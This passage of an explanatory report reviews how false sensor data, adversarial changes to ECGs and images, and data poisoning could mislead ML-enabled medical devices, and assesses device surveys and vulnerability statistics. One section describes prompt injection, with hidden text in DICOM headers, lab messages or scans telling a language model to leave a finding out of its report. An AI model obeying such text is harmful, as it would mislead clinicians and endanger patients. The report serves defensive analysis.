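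Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, showed that false readings can raise insulin doses even when the dosing software uses no machine learning. They fitted a commercial continuous glucose monitor into a small chamber and pumped glucose solution through the chamber. Once a minute, the pumps adjusted the solution's strength to follow a simulated patient's glucose level. The sensor's readings went through a phone to OpenAPS, an open-source program that calculates insulin doses from fixed equations. The simulated patient's glucose then responded to each dose.

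During the attack, a phone app replaced the readings stored on the sensor with higher ones. OpenAPS recommended more insulin than it had without the attack, although the simulated patient did not need it. The sensor's average error rose from 3.6% to 18.8%. CGMs normally shut down when their readings change in a way that suggests a fault, but this one kept working. The team reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

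The 2024 experiment assumed that an attacker could deliver false readings, an important gap that Bird and colleagues filled by delivering them on real hardware. However, their attack test used no physical insulin pump and involved one simulated adult eating one 60-gram meal, repeated three times. So far, one team has changed the readings of a real sensor and another has misled a machine learning model with recorded data, but neither has done both.

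Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ROAST*, attacked a hospital model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, by raising patients' recorded heart rates to between 120 and 140 beats per minute. A nurse would find a heart rate of 130 worrying too. The researchers also attacked a model that predicts whether patients will die, by setting the recorded pacemaker rate to between 150 and 200. The highest rate in the data was 130, so the model had never seen such values, and a basic range check might have caught them.

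### From a wrong prediction to a wrong dose

The 2024 experiment ended with a predicted glucose level. It did not calculate an insulin dose or involve a patient or pump. The paper's warning about fatal overdoses therefore depends on steps the researchers did not test, including any limit the dosing software might apply.

GlucOS, the system that Venugopalan and colleagues built and tried with seven people, has such a limit. Each time a new CGM reading arrives, a neural network and a simpler formula each calculate an insulin dose. The neural network is designed to anticipate future glucose, whereas the formula uses only current sensor and pump readings. The software normally follows the neural network, but compares the two over the past three hours. If the network's total exceeds the formula's by more than three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount the patient needs even without eating,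 the software reduces the dose.

This limit would restrict the damage from a faulty or malicious model, but it would do much less against a false reading, because the formula uses the same CGM as the neural network. If the sensor reports 250 when the true level is 90, both will calculate a higher insulin dose, and the software will set its limit from the false value. Venugopalan and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody has tampered with the sensor. A fixed maximum dose would not depend on the reading, but it might also block a large dose that the patient needed.

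In June 2024, Venugopalan and colleagues wrote that automated insulin delivery systems did not use deep neural networks, partly because an unexplained error could do harm. The 2024 experiment is therefore more relevant to apps that advise patients than to systems that control a pump directly.

### Changes that a person would ignore

Machine learning adds a different kind of error, in which the model's answer changes although a person would see no meaningful difference in the data. Researchers often describe the attack as a search for a change *δ*, smaller than some limit, such that *F*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *F*(*x*), where *F* is the model and *x* is a genuine input. In the 2024 glucose experiment, the limits restricted the values that the false readings could take, but not how far they could differ from the genuine readings.

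Such errors are possible partly because many models combine thousands of input values, and slight changes to each value can add up to a large effect if they all favour the wrong answer. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (2024) notes that linear models are vulnerable as well as deep neural networks. An electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, gives an attacker many values to adjust. A CGM produces only about 12 readings an hour, which probably leaves less room for this kind of attack.

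*ROAST* includes a version of the glucose attack that changes each reading by at most 20 mg/dL. For a true reading of 120 mg/dL, that is about 17%, within the 10% to 20% that Bird and colleagues give as the usual limits for a CGM's average error. A patient could easily mistake the change for ordinary inaccuracy. But it would also move a fasting patient's reading from normal to high, so even this small change could mislead a simple rule when the true value was close to a threshold. The researchers used the attack mainly to test detectors and didn't measure how often it would lead to a wrong dose.

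ECGs provide clearer examples. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019) used 8,528 recordings from a public competition, each between 9 seconds and about a minute long. The task was to sort them into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular rhythm), other rhythms and recordings too noisy to read. The researchers built a neural network that matched the best results, then misled it by adding fine changes to the recordings. They made these changes smooth so that the altered recordings would still look like natural heartbeats.

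In *ECGadv* (2019), three cardiologists classified original and altered recordings and gave each altered recording the same label as its original. They noticed subtle differences but thought the recording equipment might have caused them. Most of the changes were in the low parts of the wave, whereas the cardiologists judged the rhythm from the distance between peaks. A doctor who read the trace would therefore still reach the right diagnosis, but one who read only the software's result would not.

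*ECGGuard* (2026) still describes deep ECG models as vulnerable to small, structured changes, and notes that they often rely on different features from cardiologists. The paper is about watermarking, which adds a hidden mark to a recording. Even a benign mark that barely affects signal quality could change a model's diagnosis, so the paper recommends testing for this directly.

To alter each recording individually, an attacker has to obtain it, work out a suitable change and send it on. A single pattern that worked on any patient's recording would be more practical. *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) found that very faint patterns work poorly across patients because heartbeats differ too much between people. Larger changes that resembled signs of disease worked better. The paper's pattern misled the model it was designed for on most recordings, but its success rate on other models and datasets ranged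 from roughly 30% to 60%. When it worked, the model nearly always reported a heart attack.

Jia and Liao's larger changes are more like the false glucose readings and the CT scans with tumours added or removed than like faint noise. The altered data show a plausible patient with a different condition, and a more accurate model might respond in the same way. Jia and Liao say cardiologists found the altered traces plausible, but don't report how many took part or how often the traces deceived them.

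Models that read medical images have similar problems. *ROAST* cites a 2021 study in which several systems for diagnosing COVID-19 gave wrong answers with high confidence after someone altered their inputs. A clinic that sends only uncertain cases to a specialist would miss these errors.

### Instructions hidden in medical data

A language model receives its instructions and the material it should analyse as one sequence of text, and may treat part of the material as an instruction. This is known as prompt injection. A model that also handles images can read words inside a picture, including words too faint or small for a person to notice.

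On a hospital's data path, an attacker could put such text in the header of a DICOM file, in a laboratory message or in the scan itself. They could use it to tell the model to leave a finding out of its report, without having to calculate thousands of tiny changes. This attack would not work on a conventional image classifier such as IDx-DR, the retinal screening software, because it cannot follow written instructions. The devices on the FDA's list do not use generative AI, so the risk concerns other software that hospitals use with medical data, for example to summarise patient records or draft reports.

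### Poisoning through shared equipment

Most of the devices that Elnawawy and colleagues consider vulnerable to data poisoning are in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where patients share equipment. Their two examples are the video-based monitor Oxehealth Vital Signs and a program that reconstructs X-ray images.

Even an attacker who controlled the shared equipment for a long time could affect the new model only if the manufacturer collected the altered recordings for retraining and enough of them passed its checks. The manufacturer would then distribute the error to hospitals, including those whose equipment nobody had attacked.

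The source of the labels would also affect whether the manufacturer notices false data. Suppose an attacker adds a realistic tumour to a scan and a radiologist marks it as cancer. The manufacturer would then have a false image with a matching label, and little reason to question either. A label from a biopsy would contradict the image, and someone might investigate.

Nobody has demonstrated poisoning on either product. For the X-ray program, the 2024 paper cites research on a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays, which is a different task from reconstructing an image. This attack is also possible only if the manufacturer retrains its model on data from customers, which Elnawawy and colleagues don't establish for either product.

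A patient's own sensor might be enough to poison a personalised model. In the glucose experiment, each personal model learned from about five weeks of one patient's readings. If a compromised CGM supplied false values throughout that time, the model could learn the wrong relationship between meals, insulin and glucose. It might then keep giving bad advice after the patient replaced the sensor. The experiment did not test this.

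### Would a clinician or patient notice?

False data may do no harm if someone recognises the error before acting on it. Elnawawy and colleagues argue that medical staff may not always do so. Measurements vary widely even between patients with the same condition, so an unusual value is not necessarily suspicious. In emergencies or rare procedures, staff may have no earlier results from the patient for comparison. The NuVasive Pulse System, for example, monitors a patient's nerves during spinal surgery, when the surgeon may have no time to question a reading. These arguments are reasonable, but the researchers did not test them on clinicians.

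The few tests with human readers had mixed results. The cardiologists in *ECGadv* diagnosed the altered recordings correctly, although they did not suspect an attack. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder* (2026), three cardiologists tried to tell real ECGs from model-generated ones in a set of 50. They were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time, about the same as guessing. That study was about improving wearable heart monitors, not attacks, but it suggests that a cardiologist might not recognise a completely false recording.

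Less is known about what happens when a doctor sees both an altered image and the model's wrong answer. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021) tested one diagnostic model and human readers on manipulated images, but left the direct effect of such images on radiologists' diagnoses for later research.

At home, a patient can check a CGM reading with a finger-prick test. The attacker in the 2024 experiment could not change finger-prick results, so a patient who tested before injecting insulin might have discovered the false reading. But the patient needs a reason to test, and *ROAST* points out that a believable false value may seem reasonable to a patient who is short of time or lacks medical knowledge. Automated insulin systems also exist partly to spare people such checks.

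Bird and colleagues describe a recent product recall in which CGMs from one production line reported glucose levels lower than the true ones. Some users had high glucose for days without knowing it, and the reports included 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. The cause was a manufacturing problem, not an attack. Bird and colleagues argue that people who follow their device's readings are not careless, because they are relying on a prescribed product that has passed safety tests.

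## Why is securing the ML device alone not enough?

Elnawawy and colleagues assume in their glucose scenario that the insulin pump is secure against known flaws and the ML engine runs on a secure cloud server. The attacker can still cause a wrong prediction because the false readings come from equipment the engine is set up to trust. Like Mitra and colleagues, they conclude that securing the ML-enabled device is not enough to protect the patient.

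The conclusion depends on three claims:

- Proof that a reading came from a particular sensor is not proof that the reading is true.
- Patients and hospitals assemble the system after the sale, from products the manufacturer did not choose.
- Flaws that look minor separately can be serious together.

Nobody has measured how much combining flaws helps an attacker, but the evidence for the other two claims is good.

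### A genuine sensor can send a false reading

Encryption hides data from anyone without the right key. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. Typically, the sensor uses a secret key to calculate a short code from each message, and the receiver checks that the code matches. Someone who alters the message without the key can't produce a matching code. Authentication would probably have stopped the McAfee researchers who posed as a bedside monitor, because their computer would not have had the real monitor's key.

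A message authentication code lets the ML engine check that a reading came from the patient's own sensor and wasn't changed in transit, but it doesn't show that the reading is correct. Suppose a patient's glucose is 90 mg/dL and compromised firmware in the sensor reports 250. The sensor calculates a valid code for 250, so the reading passes the ML engine's check even though it is 160 mg/dL too high.

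The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which gives manufacturers non-binding advice, partly recognises this problem. It warns that authentication is only reliable if the keys stay secret and the devices that hold them are not compromised. But it also states that authenticity "implies that data is accurate", which is too strong, because an authenticated reading can still be wrong if the sensor that produced it is inaccurate.

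Faulty sensors can cause the same problem without an attacker. The recall that Bird and colleagues described involved Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors, some of which reported glucose levels that were too low. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* gives a later count of 860 serious injuries and seven deaths by 7 January 2026. The sensors were genuine and the phone apps were not at fault, so even perfect authentication between them would not have blocked the wrong readings. The FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* covers a separate problem in which some Libre 3 sensors read too high, the same direction of error as in the glucose experiment.

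These recalls show that a genuine device can produce false data and that people act on it. They provide little evidence of how well an attack would work, because the false readings came from manufacturing faults and weren't chosen to mislead a model.

Once Abbott had found the fault, knowing which sensor had sent the readings was useful because patients could enter its serial number on a website to learn whether it was affected. Abbott also told them to use a blood glucose meter when the sensor's readings didn't match their symptoms or expectations. The meter can reveal a false reading because it measures the patient's glucose independently of the sensor.

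### Patients and hospitals finish the system

A manufacturer can test its own software before selling it, but often can't test the customer's whole system, because nobody has assembled it yet. According to Elnawawy and colleagues, the insulin advice app DreaMed Advisor Pro works with nine models of continuous glucose monitor and with any conventional glucose meter that has regulatory approval. One patient might use the app with a vulnerable phone and another with a vulnerable meter.

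The number of combinations grows quickly. If the app also supported five phone operating systems and four insulin pumps, and each patient used one CGM, one phone and one pump, there would be 9 × 5 × 4 = 180 configurations to test. Supporting a tenth CGM would add 20 more. Only the figure of nine CGMs comes from the real product, and the total leaves out conventional meters, home routers and different versions of the same software.

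Testers could reduce the work by choosing configurations that together include every possible pair of products. In this example, 45 of the 180 are enough. Testing those would reveal a problem between a particular CGM and a particular phone, but could miss one that occurs only when a certain pump is also connected. Testing also has to be repeated when new flaws are discovered. A flaw in one phone operating system would affect 36 of the 180 configurations.

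Risk also depends on how the customer uses a product. In the FDA's example, a simple, unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but one in a safety-critical control loop needs many more. The manufacturer's assessment might be correct at the time of sale but out of date once a hospital connects the thermometer to other equipment. Elnawawy and colleagues add that medical devices typically don't receive routine security updates, so a system that was safe when the patient set it up may not stay safe.

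The FDA advises manufacturers to plan for the least secure setting they can expect, which for hospitals means assuming that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop or replay messages. A manufacturer that follows this advice doesn't need to know much about each customer's network. But protecting messages from a hostile network would not stop a compromised sensor from sending a false reading that passes authentication.

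### The chance that at least one peripheral is weak

Each additional peripheral is another possible way in. Suppose a system has five peripherals, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that lets an attacker alter data on its way to the model. The chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Making the ML engine's software more secure would not change this figure, because the engine is not one of the five peripherals. Making one peripheral perfectly secure would reduce the figure to 34%, and halving the risk in all five would reduce it to 23%.

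The 10% figure is invented, and a realistic one would be hard to obtain. The FDA considers it impossible to calculate the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data or modelling, and recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit a flaw instead.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because different companies often use the same components. The FDA mentions URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, two groups of vulnerabilities in widely used third-party components that raised safety concerns about many kinds of medical device. If the only possible flaw were in one component that all five peripherals shared, the chance that at least one was weak would be 10%, not 41%, but the flaw would expose all five at once.

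Even the 41% is not the chance that a patient comes to harm, because someone would have to exploit the flaw, the false data would have to produce a dangerous output, and a patient or clinician would have to act on that output.

### Minor flaws can combine

Elnawawy and colleagues give the example of a patient whose glucose meter has a flaw that lets an attacker change readings and whose phone has a flaw that only lets the attacker see data. An analyst who assessed the two separately would consider the meter the greater risk and might give the phone a low priority. Common scoring methods such as CVSS also rate one flaw at a time.

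The phone flaw matters because the phone's data helps the attacker choose believable false readings, as in the glucose scenario. For instance, a rise in glucose would fit a large meal but might look suspicious if the patient had eaten nothing and had recently taken insulin.

Someone who can see an insulin pump's commands but not change them poses a low risk to the pump itself. Elnawawy and colleagues rate the same access as a high risk to the whole system, because knowing the doses could help an attacker mislead the ML model more often with the same or smaller changes to the glucose readings.

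This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the simulated attacker could always see the patient's other data. Repeating the attack with that data hidden would show how much the read access contributes.

Later work by overlapping teams has not filled this gap. *SAM* (Hallajiyan et al., 2024) does not cover attacks that inject data at several points at once, leaving them for future research. Each scenario that Hallajiyan et al. generated with *SAMD* in 2026 starts from a single vulnerability.

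Read access is probably most useful to an attacker when the ML engine checks whether readings are plausible. If an app accepts any number, the attacker has less reason to study the patient's meals. Better checks in the app could therefore make the phone flaw more important, because the attacker would need the phone's data to get past them.

Systems with both flaws would be less common than systems with either one. If 10% of patients had a meter with the write flaw and, independently, 10% had a phone with the read flaw, only 1% would have both. The phone flaw deserves a higher rating in systems with both flaws, but not necessarily on every phone.

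Flaws can also combine through shared keys. If two devices use the same secret key, an attacker who can read it on one may be able to send authenticated messages as the other, and so write to the data path. The FDA advises manufacturers to design systems so that the full compromise of one device can't reveal the keys of others. It also warns against using serial numbers as keys, partly because a recall may make them public.

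### What the ML-enabled device can still do

An ML-enabled device can help defend against compromised peripherals by checking its inputs. It can reject messages without a valid code, readings outside the possible range and changes too fast to be real. It can also compare a CGM reading with a recent finger-prick result. Together, these checks would block many of the cruder attacks, so securing the device is worthwhile even though it is not enough.

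Such checks can only use the information the device receives. If the CGM is its only source of glucose data, a believable false reading of 250 may look exactly like a true one. Protecting the engine's software better would not help it tell them apart. A finger-prick result might help, but it comes from another peripheral and requires the patient to do a test.

The FDA also suggests requiring a physical action, such as pressing a switch, before a device carries out an operation that could cause harm if the command were not genuine. On an insulin pump, this could stop a remote attacker from ordering a dose directly. It would be less useful against false readings, because a patient who saw a glucose level of 250 would have good reason to press the switch.

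### Closed systems and interoperability

A company could avoid many of these problems by making its own sensor, app, ML engine and pump and refusing to connect them to other companies' products. It would know what every part contained, could install the keys at the factory and would have far fewer configurations to test.

Some devices are already close to being closed systems. Seven of the 20 that Elnawawy and colleagues examined use no third-party peripherals. But at least five of those seven, including the One Drop glucose monitor, use Bluetooth or an internet connection, which an attacker could still target. A closed system can also produce false data without an attack if the manufacturer's own sensor is faulty.

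The main cost of closed systems is interoperability, the ability of products from different companies to work together. Mitra and colleagues describe a patient movement in favour of open systems that people can adapt to their needs. The FDA has encouraged this by defining three types of interoperable component for automated insulin delivery:

- pumps that can take commands from a separate controller
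- CGMs that can send readings to other connected devices
- software controllers that calculate doses and can work with these pumps and CGMs

The FDA intends these components to communicate reliably and securely, so it doesn't treat interoperability as a reason to give up security. Five of the seven automated insulin delivery systems listed by Mitra and colleagues use components with these designations.

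In practice, these systems are neither fully open nor fully closed. The list shows only one or two compatible CGM models for each system. The Tandem Mobi system, for example, has one pump and two CGMs. With the five phone operating systems assumed earlier, that would give 10 configurations rather than 180. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan and colleagues suggest that manufacturers consider the security of each peripheral when they decide which ones to support.

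A short list of approved products can leave a patient with no alternative if one of them develops a problem. Twiist's only listed CGM, for example, is the FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus, and Abbott later recalled some sensors of that model for low readings. A system that accepted several brands would be harder to test, but its users could switch to another brand.

### Is medicine different from other industries?

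Hallajiyan and colleagues argue in *SAMD* that ML-enabled medical devices differ fundamentally from industrial control systems, cars and home Internet of Things products. In those fields, they write, one manufacturer typically designs and integrates both the device and its cloud software, whereas medical systems combine products from several companies, and the people who assemble them lack security expertise. The paper cites no evidence for this comparison.

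The claim is most convincing for cars. A car contains parts from many suppliers, but the carmaker chooses them and tests the finished vehicle before selling it. Factories are a weaker example because they often combine sensors and controllers from different companies on site, although engineers usually do the work. The claim is weakest for homes, where people routinely connect lights, locks, cameras and speakers from different brands. A lock's manufacturer may run its own cloud service, but it doesn't choose the customer's router or phone.

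The description of medicine as lacking expertise is also too broad. It fits a patient setting up a glucose monitor better than a hospital connecting a CT scanner. Many hospitals have technical staff who install and maintain equipment, and Elnawawy and colleagues expect hospitals and clinics to have larger security budgets than patients at home.

Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that smart homes and industrial control systems also use connected ML, but argue that medical risks are harder to analyse because physiological data is more complex and varies widely between people. The large differences between patients in their glucose experiment give some support to the point about variation. However, they did not run a comparable test on industrial data, so the results don't show that medical risks are harder to analyse than industrial ones.

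The FDA includes ANSI/ISA 62443-4-1, a standard written for industrial automation and control systems, among the frameworks that medical device manufacturers could use for secure development. This suggests that medical device security and industrial control security have a good deal in common.

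## How exposed are the devices now in use?

No published study appears to have tested a representative sample of ML-enabled devices together with the equipment that supplies their data. The closest substitutes are two surveys of public documents, conducted by overlapping teams. In 2024, Elnawawy and colleagues found that 9 of 20 FDA-authorised devices had compatible peripherals affected by a known attack or flaw. In 2025, Mitra and colleagues judged 11 of 15 devices to be susceptible to false data injection.

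The rise from 45% to 73% doesn't mean that devices became less secure, because the second team chose different devices and looked for flaws in more kinds of equipment.

### How the two surveys counted

The FDA had authorised 521 ML-enabled devices by late 2022, too many for Elnawawy and colleagues to examine by hand. They picked 20 to cover as many medical fields and uses as possible. Ten are software alone and ten are sold with hardware. The sample covers 13 of the FDA's 15 fields, leaving out dentistry and haematology because the team could not find enough information about any device in either.

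The survey's 20 devices were picked for variety. Only two are radiology devices, although radiology makes up about three-quarters of the FDA's list. The survey therefore doesn't show that 45% of all authorised devices have a vulnerable peripheral.

Of the 11 devices without a listed flaw, seven use no third-party peripherals. The team found no flaw in sensors compatible with the other four, but it looked for only one example per device and did not attempt a complete search.

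Three of the devices sold with hardware had a match, compared with six of those sold as software alone. This seems to favour hardware products, but the difference may reflect the use of third-party peripherals. All three hardware products with a match relied on other companies' equipment. The other seven hardware products were the only devices that did not.

Twelve devices appear in both surveys. Six of them had a listed flaw in 2024 and eight in 2025. The increase comes from d-Nav and WellDoc BlueStar, for which the second survey covered more than the sensors. All three devices added in 2025 had a listed flaw, while five of the eight that the team dropped had none.

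Mitra and colleagues don't explain what makes a device "susceptible", but exactly 11 rows of their table cite a flaw in a compatible product. The other four list only general connections, such as Bluetooth or the internet. One of the four is the One Drop glucose monitor, but the paper also describes a published attack on a similar system, so the evidence against One Drop is arguably stronger than the evidence against several of the 11.

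### Guessed models and mismatched products

Manufacturers often don't disclose which ML technique they use. When the FDA summary and the company's website didn't name it, Elnawawy and colleagues looked for published models that did the same task with similar data and assumed that the product used the same technique. They marked six of their 20 entries as guesses. The 2025 table has seven guesses among its 15 entries.

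Even the entries not marked as guesses are uncertain. The 2024 and 2025 surveys list different techniques for at least five of the 12 devices they share, and the first table marked none of those five as a guess. The entry for BrainScope TBI, which assesses brain injuries, changed from a combination of neural networks to logistic regression, a much simpler method. The d-Nav entry changed from an LSTM and another neural network to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

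The technique matters because the teams used it to search for known attacks. For d-Nav, the 2025 table cites research on a reinforcement learning system that coordinates charging in electricity grids. For four different devices, including Air Next, which measures breathing, it cites the same study of medical image classifiers. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that finding an attack on a technique doesn't prove a particular product is vulnerable to it.

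The matches between peripherals and CVE records have a similar problem. The table lists the product named in the CVE record matched to each of the nine devices in the 2024 survey.

| ML-enabled device | Data source | Product in the cited record | Is the match plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CardioLogs | Portable heart monitor | Medtronic's Conexus radio protocol | Only with Medtronic equipment |
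| Deep Learning Image Reconstruction | X-ray machine | GE Healthcare Discovery | Yes, where a hospital uses an affected model |
| Paige Prostate | Scanner for tissue slides | Philips MRI scanners | No, wrong type of scanner |
| GI Genius | Endoscope camera | Shekar Endoscope | Doubtful, apparently a consumer product |
| EarliPoint | Camera | H264WebCam | Doubtful, apparently ordinary webcam software |
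| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Video camera | Sony IPELA E series network camera | Possible |
| NuVasive Pulse System | Infrared-sensitive camera | Sony IPELA E series network camera | Doubtful in spinal surgery |
| IDx-DR | Retinal camera and computer | Windows 7 | Only if the clinic's computer runs it |
| Iris | Retinal camera and computer | Windows 7 | Only if the clinic's computer runs it |

Only three of the nine records clearly concern medical products. One of those, Paige Prostate, looks for cancer in digital images of tissue slides rather than in MRI scans.

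The Shekar Endoscope appears to be an inexpensive inspection camera that connects by Wi-Fi. A hospital is unlikely to use one for a colonoscopy, so the record is weak evidence about GI Genius. The webcam record dates from 2010, and EarliPoint, which helps diagnose autism in young children, is sold with its own hardware.

A flaw in a consumer product can still expose a medical device. Patients run d-Nav on ordinary phones, so an Android flaw is relevant to it. A vulnerability record is relevant only if the product it names could be on the device's data path, and for about half of the nine devices that is doubtful or clearly untrue. Even a good match does not show that an attack would work.

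The surveys are therefore better evidence of where to look than of how many devices an attacker could compromise. Some of the errors could also understate the risk, because the team stopped at the first match and may have missed flaws in real endoscope cameras.

### Missing security assessments

Both teams also checked what manufacturers had told the FDA about security. Elnawawy and colleagues report that over 80% of manufacturers either gave no information about their risk assessment or used an inadequate method. Mitra and colleagues report the same for over 65% of devices, using FDA summaries available up to April 2025.

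The first figure can't come from the 20 devices in the 2024 survey. The survey's table shows no assessment for 11 of them and inadequate information for another, so 12 of the 20, or 60%. The paper also says that 12% of manufacturers used existing assessment techniques, but 12% of 20 would be 2.4 devices. The team must have counted a different group, perhaps the FDA's whole list, but the paper doesn't give the group's size.

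Both figures combine manufacturers that said nothing with manufacturers that used a method the researchers considered inadequate. Neither paper gives a clear test for "inadequate", and the standard seems very strict, because both teams consider even the established techniques insufficient for connected ML systems.

*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,105 public summaries of manufacturers' submissions from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. It found no relevant evidence in 586 of them, and none of the other 519 covered all six principles. Manufacturers may have done work that doesn't appear in these summaries, which leave out much of the full submission.

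The fall from 80% to 65% probably reflects some improvement. No summary mentioned a security risk assessment until 2014, according to Mitra and colleagues, and mentions have become more common since. Since March 2023, US law has also required manufacturers of new connected devices to submit plans for handling vulnerabilities. *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, notes that the law doesn't apply to devices already on the market unless the manufacturer submits a new application for a changed version.

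If both percentages describe the FDA's whole list, about half of the devices added between the two counts still lacked an adequate public account of their security. This is a rough estimate, because the first team doesn't say which devices its percentage covers and the FDA sometimes adds older devices to the list.

### Failures reported to the FDA

The FDA also collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report suspected device-related events, and clinicians and patients may do so voluntarily. Mitra and colleagues found over 1,460 reports about ML-enabled devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8%, or roughly 114, concerned injuries.

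About 60.7% of the reported problems were linked to poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or to false negatives, in which a device misses a condition that is present. The most common problems include poor image quality (421 reports), false negatives (103) and high readings (73). Another 295 reports have no problem recorded.

It's unclear how the team arrived at 60.7%. The listed categories that fit the description add up to 677, which is 65% of the listed problems but only 46% of 1,460. The grouping also mixes causes with effects. A blurred image is a bad input, whereas a false negative is a wrong output that either a bad input or a model error could cause.

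Mitra and colleagues cite an earlier study that is consistent with this. In 2023, Lyell and colleagues traced over 80% of reported events involving ML-enabled devices to problems with acquiring data.

These reports describe equipment failures and are not evidence of attacks, but some of the failures occurred on the same connections that an attacker might use. In a 2019 report, a Bluetooth problem caused the Zio AT heart monitoring system to miss an irregular rhythm. A recall of the Dario glucose system covered 126,271 units because its Android app could record the same reading twice. Another recall affected only eight BodyGuardian heart monitoring kits, whose phone software might not have been correctly paired with the monitors. The monitoring centre could have received inaccurate data and misjudged the patients' conditions.

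These cases, like the faulty glucose sensors, show that bad data can get through without an attacker, but they don't show how often a deliberate attack would succeed.

The number of reports can't be turned into a failure rate, because MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device without trouble. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) describes underreporting and inconsistencies in the database and treats its counts as lower bounds. The accuracy of a report also depends on how well the reporter understood what happened. A nurse who sees an impossible reading may report a malfunction, whatever caused it.

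Some recalls concern security. A possible vulnerability involving insulin pumps' remote controls led to a Class 1 recall, the FDA's most serious category. Over 90,000 people were using the affected pumps in 2019. A Class 2 recall, listed under 2020, covered over 64,000 pumps. Someone nearby might have been able to connect wirelessly to one of these, change its settings and control insulin delivery.

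Mitra and colleagues describe both recalls as involving potential vulnerabilities and report no attacks. Neither recall was about an ML model, and an attacker who could control a pump directly would not need to mislead a model. The recalls are still relevant to ML-enabled systems because a pump may also supply the insulin history that a model uses to predict glucose.

### Where the 53% figure comes from

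Mitra and colleagues also repeat the widely quoted statistic that 53% of connected medical and Internet of Things devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities. They attribute it to a "recent" FBI notice and cite the 2023 GAO report, which also credits the FBI.

The FBI's *Unpatched and Outdated Medical Devices Provide Cyber Attack Opportunities* (2022) takes the figure from a January 2022 report by a cybersecurity company that it doesn't name. The company was Cynerio, which sells security systems to hospitals. It announced the finding on 19 January 2022 in *Cynerio Research Finds Critical Medical Device Risks Continue to Threaten Hospital Security* (Hahn, 2022).

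Cynerio analysed network traffic from more than 10 million devices at over 300 hospitals and other healthcare facilities. These facilities all had Cynerio's product installed already, so they may not be typical. The 53% figure covers "other IoT devices" as well as medical devices, and it is almost five years old.

Another Cynerio finding is more relevant to the retinal camera case. Devices running versions of Windows older than Windows 10 made up most of those it saw in pharmacology, oncology and laboratories, and were the largest group in radiology, neurology and surgery. The release doesn't mention eye clinics, but a diagnostic computer running Windows 7 would not have been unusual in 2022.

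Claroty (2025) analysed over 2.25 million connected medical devices at 351 healthcare organisations, counting only flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It found such flaws in 9% of the devices, or about 200,000, and 99% of the organisations had at least one affected device. Among imaging systems, such as CT and MRI scanners, 8% had both an insecure internet connection and a flaw linked to ransomware, software that locks or encrypts an organisation's data so that criminals can demand payment. The share was 20% for hospital information systems, which manage patient records and administrative data.

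Cynerio's 53% and Claroty's 9% measure different things, so the drop doesn't show that hospitals became safer. Cynerio counted flaws rated critical, whether or not anyone had exploited them, and included non-medical equipment. Claroty counted only flaws known to have been exploited. Claroty also sells security products to hospitals, and its press release doesn't explain how it chose the 351 organisations.

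Claroty's measure is probably more useful for planning, because an attacker is more likely to use a method that already works. But criminals have chosen those methods mainly to steal data or extort money, so a list based on them might never include a flaw that would let someone alter a glucose reading.

Other counts vary just as much. The FBI notice cites a 2021 estimate of 6.2 vulnerabilities per medical device. A 2023 report from Health-ISAC, through which healthcare companies share security information, found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 products, about one each. Mitra and colleagues, who cite the report, add that 160 of these vulnerabilities had publicly available exploits, meaning ready-made ways to use them. Most of the 993 were in health IT applications rather than bedside equipment.

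In 2026, the security company RunSafe surveyed 551 people in the US, the UK and Germany about their equipment instead of scanning it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks*. Business Wire reports that 44% said they used devices with known, unpatched vulnerabilities, and 28% operated devices that their manufacturers no longer supported. These are shares of organisations, so they can't be compared with Cynerio's or Claroty's shares of devices, because a hospital with one unpatched monitor counts the same as a hospital with a thousand.

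Healthcare Innovation's *Healthcare Raises the Bar on Medical Device Security, But Vulnerabilities Remain* describes the 44% as the share of organisations running unsupported devices with unpatched flaws. That can't be right if only 28% run any unsupported devices.

### More recorded flaws, few of them exploited

The number of known flaws has risen sharply since both surveys. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*, reports that more than 100,000 were recorded between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. The count comes from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI.

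Attackers exploit only a small share of the security flaws that are found. *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles* cites VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit 1.3% of the flaws found by AI, about the same share as for flaws found by other methods.

Attacks can increase even if only a small share of vulnerabilities is exploited, because the total is growing. Greig (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 newly disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google and VulnCheck must define exploitation differently, since 1.3% of 100,000 vulnerabilities would be 1,300.

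These figures cover all kinds of software, most of it unrelated to medicine, but they affect how to read the two device surveys. The 2024 team found no flaw in the sensors used with KIDScore D3, a program that assesses embryos, but a search today would cover far more records. As the catalogue grows, almost every device will have some compatible product with a known flaw. A count like 11 of 15 will then be of little use, and analysts will need to know which flaws allow someone to change data and which products are in use.

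### Attacks on record

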